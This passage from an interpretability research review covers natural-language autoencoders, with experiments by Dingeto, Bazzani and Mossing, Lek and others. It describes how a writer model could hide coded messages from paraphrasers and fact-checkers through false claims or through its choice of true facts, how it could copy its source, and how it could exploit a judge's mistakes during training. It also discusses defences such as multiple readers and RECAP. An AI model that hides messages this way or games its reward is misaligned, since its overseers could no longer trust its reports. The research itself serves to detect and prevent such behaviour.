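| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 | 83% |
| Word order shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
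| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

The reader depends on what the content words mean and, to a lesser extent, on their order.

An ideal paraphraser treats texts with the same meaning alike, so a reader that sees only the paraphrase cannot tell which of them the writer chose. This blocks codes that depend on spelling, punctuation or the choice between synonyms. But a writer can also send information through its choice of meaning, which the paraphraser must preserve.

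The simplest way is to say something false, as the writers did in Dingeto's experiments with synthetic stories. If a text gives the launch date as July 9 when it is June 9, an accurate paraphrase will repeat the error.

A writer can also send a coded message using only true statements. Suppose a meeting produced eight facts and the summary has room for three. There are 56 possible selections, so the choice of facts alone can carry up to log₂ 56 ≈ 5.8 bits. A careful paraphrase preserves the message because it keeps all three facts, and a fact-checker finds nothing wrong.

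Masking has a similar limitation. Removing the content words ruins an accurate text as much as a false one, so the fall to 0.04 shows that the information is in those words but not whether they are true.

A readable text can also score well by copying its source. One of Bazzani and Mossing's experimental writers received the activations at 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. The runs of text it copied from the source averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for their standard writer. A reader given the last 12 tokens of the source instead of a description explained 64% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 80% for the autoencoder with this writer. Copying could therefore account for much of that autoencoder's score, although its results on other tests suggested that copying was not yet a major problem.

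A test that reverses one claim in a text needs an edit that changes nothing else. Dingeto found that one model changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of its edits, while another did so in 99.3%. The first model's bad edits usually rewrote the surrounding text too, which made reconstruction appear to depend on individual claims about seven times as much as it did.

### Choosing the reader for training

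Even a frozen reader has habits that the writer can exploit. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk in LineupRL by drawing new distractors from the eight most similar series at each training step, so that a caption could not succeed by ruling out one fixed set.

A frozen reader is harder to use in an autoencoder, because no existing model can turn descriptions into another model's activations. Developers first have to train one on example descriptions. They can then freeze it so that it doesn't learn a code through further training, but it may misread useful new wording.

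Another option is to reward the writer for texts that help several unrelated readers. Suppose a coded phrase raises one reader's score by 0.30 and does nothing for three others, while a plain fact raises all four scores by 0.10. Training with only the first reader favours the code. If the reward is the average gain across the four readers, the code earns 0.075 and the fact earns 0.10. If the reward is the lowest gain among them, the code earns 0 and the fact still earns 0.10.

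This works only if the readers stay frozen or learn separately from the writer, because otherwise all four could learn the code. Using the lowest gain also lets one weak reader determine the reward, which may push the writer to explain things that no person needs explained. Agreement among models does not replace a test with people. The caption and prover-verifier experiments described earlier trained their writers against one reader model at a time, so they do not show how well several readers would work.

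### A paraphraser between writer and reader

An untested proposal on an online forum would make paraphrasing part of an autoencoder's training. One or more unrelated models would reword every description before the reader saw it. A code that depended on exact wording would then rarely reach the reader, so it would rarely earn the writer a reward.

Paraphrasing during training would not stop a model from making false statements or hiding codes in its choice of what to say. It might even encourage such codes, since they would be the ones that still earned reward. A related drawback, acknowledged in the proposal, is that paraphrasing would become less useful as a later test for codes. A paraphraser might also drop exact figures or quotations that the reader needs.

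The writer's own text could also become harder to read, because training doesn't reward the writer for writing clearly if the paraphraser can turn clumsy notes into clear sentences. Developers could deal with this by giving people the paraphrase instead of the original, since the reader's score measures the paraphrase.

### Length, style and the reward

A length limit can remove irrelevant material even when it isn't a fixed sentence like the earlier one about Carthage. Zhang and Turner also told Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, and it produced elaborate metaphors about merchant networks. Reinforcement learning with a 150-token limit cut the share of descriptions mentioning Carthage to 9% within 100 iterations and 0.6% within 200. The same limit could also remove words that help a person but not the model reading the descriptions.

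Penalizing drift from the starting style is also not enough to keep the writing good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a penalty, and writing quality still declined steadily. Their reward used the logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave much better writing at the same level of reconstruction.

Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became vague when a judge rewarded true claims throughout training. For example, one description of a notice from Cornell's Korean language program mentioned only an academic event involving Korean language or culture. The standard description was more specific but named the wrong universities.

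Lek and colleagues changed what reconstruction rewards. An ordinary reader makes a single guess at the activation, so its best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two average to zero, just as all four did, so the best single guess is no better than before and the writer gets no credit for true information.

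In their method, Flow-NLA, the reader also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the copy points roughly northeast, the reader can infer east from the description "east or west", so the description earns reward. The table compares the two methods on three models. Accuracy is how well another model could answer multiple-choice questions about the source from the description alone.

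| Model and method | Accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

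The descriptions stayed about as useful and became more accurate and better written, but most of their claims lacked support in the source. A language model did all the judging, so the results do not show whether people found the descriptions easier to use.

### Human checks during training

People are too slow to score every text a writer produces in training, but they can test a sample at regular intervals. If the model reader's gain keeps rising while people's gain falls, developers can stop training or return to an earlier version. Even with sampling, detecting such a fall takes many answers. With 200 independent answers at each of two checkpoints and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a real fall of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

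Each check should also use different people. Someone who reads hundreds of texts by the same writer may learn its habits, and their results would then poorly predict a newcomer's.

A cheaper approach is to have people check an automatic judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 22 audit reports by hand, adjusted their model grader's instructions until it agreed with them, and then left the instructions fixed. They used the grader for evaluation, but a judge used as a training reward would need repeated checks because the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes, as the captioners described earlier did.

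### Training the model that the text describes

No change to the writer or reader can recover a fact that the described model's activation does not contain. Dingeto's RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) therefore trains the described model itself. Developers choose some facts in advance and attach small linear predictors to one of the model's layers. The model then trains to minimize

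language-modelling loss + w · (loss of the small predictors)

where w sets how much the predictors matter. This encourages the model to keep the chosen facts in its activations in a simple form. Because the predictors could develop their own private arrangement with the model, Dingeto measured success with a new probe trained afterwards.

In the experiments with synthetic stories, the new probe recovered the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New writers trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. In the story about Mia described earlier, the new writer got the forest and the compass right. It still invented the ending, but the reconstruction did not depend on that detail.

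The results were weaker for Pythia-160M. Dingeto chose 64 common content words and trained the model to keep a record of which of them had appeared recently. The AUC is how often the probe ranks a case where a word is present above one where it is absent.

| | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe, AUC | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words the writer listed that were present | 6% | 44% |
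| Words present that the writer listed | 7% | 29% |

The writer listed far more correct words than before but still conveyed only part of what the probe could find. When the probe found the same share of the words present as the writer did, about 80% of the words it picked were correct. A larger reader and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap. Codes may also have remained, since reconstruction still depended on many words that were not in the text.

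The language-modelling loss rose by about 0.010 nats for 64 words, too little to distinguish from zero. For 512 words it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which raises perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, by about 15% to 22%. In one early run with 512 words, the predictors reached a low loss by nearly always predicting "absent", and the new probe showed that the model had kept nothing useful. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed this.

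Training with the predictors also has to continue. When Dingeto trained the model further without them, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

Dingeto also found that someone could make a description false while keeping its reconstruction score high, but that the probe still detected the false claims. This protection covers only the chosen facts; for other words, the probe did no better than it did on the ordinary model. RECAP shows only what an activation stores, not what the model uses. Altering the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour, so a description could report those facts correctly and still not explain what the model did.
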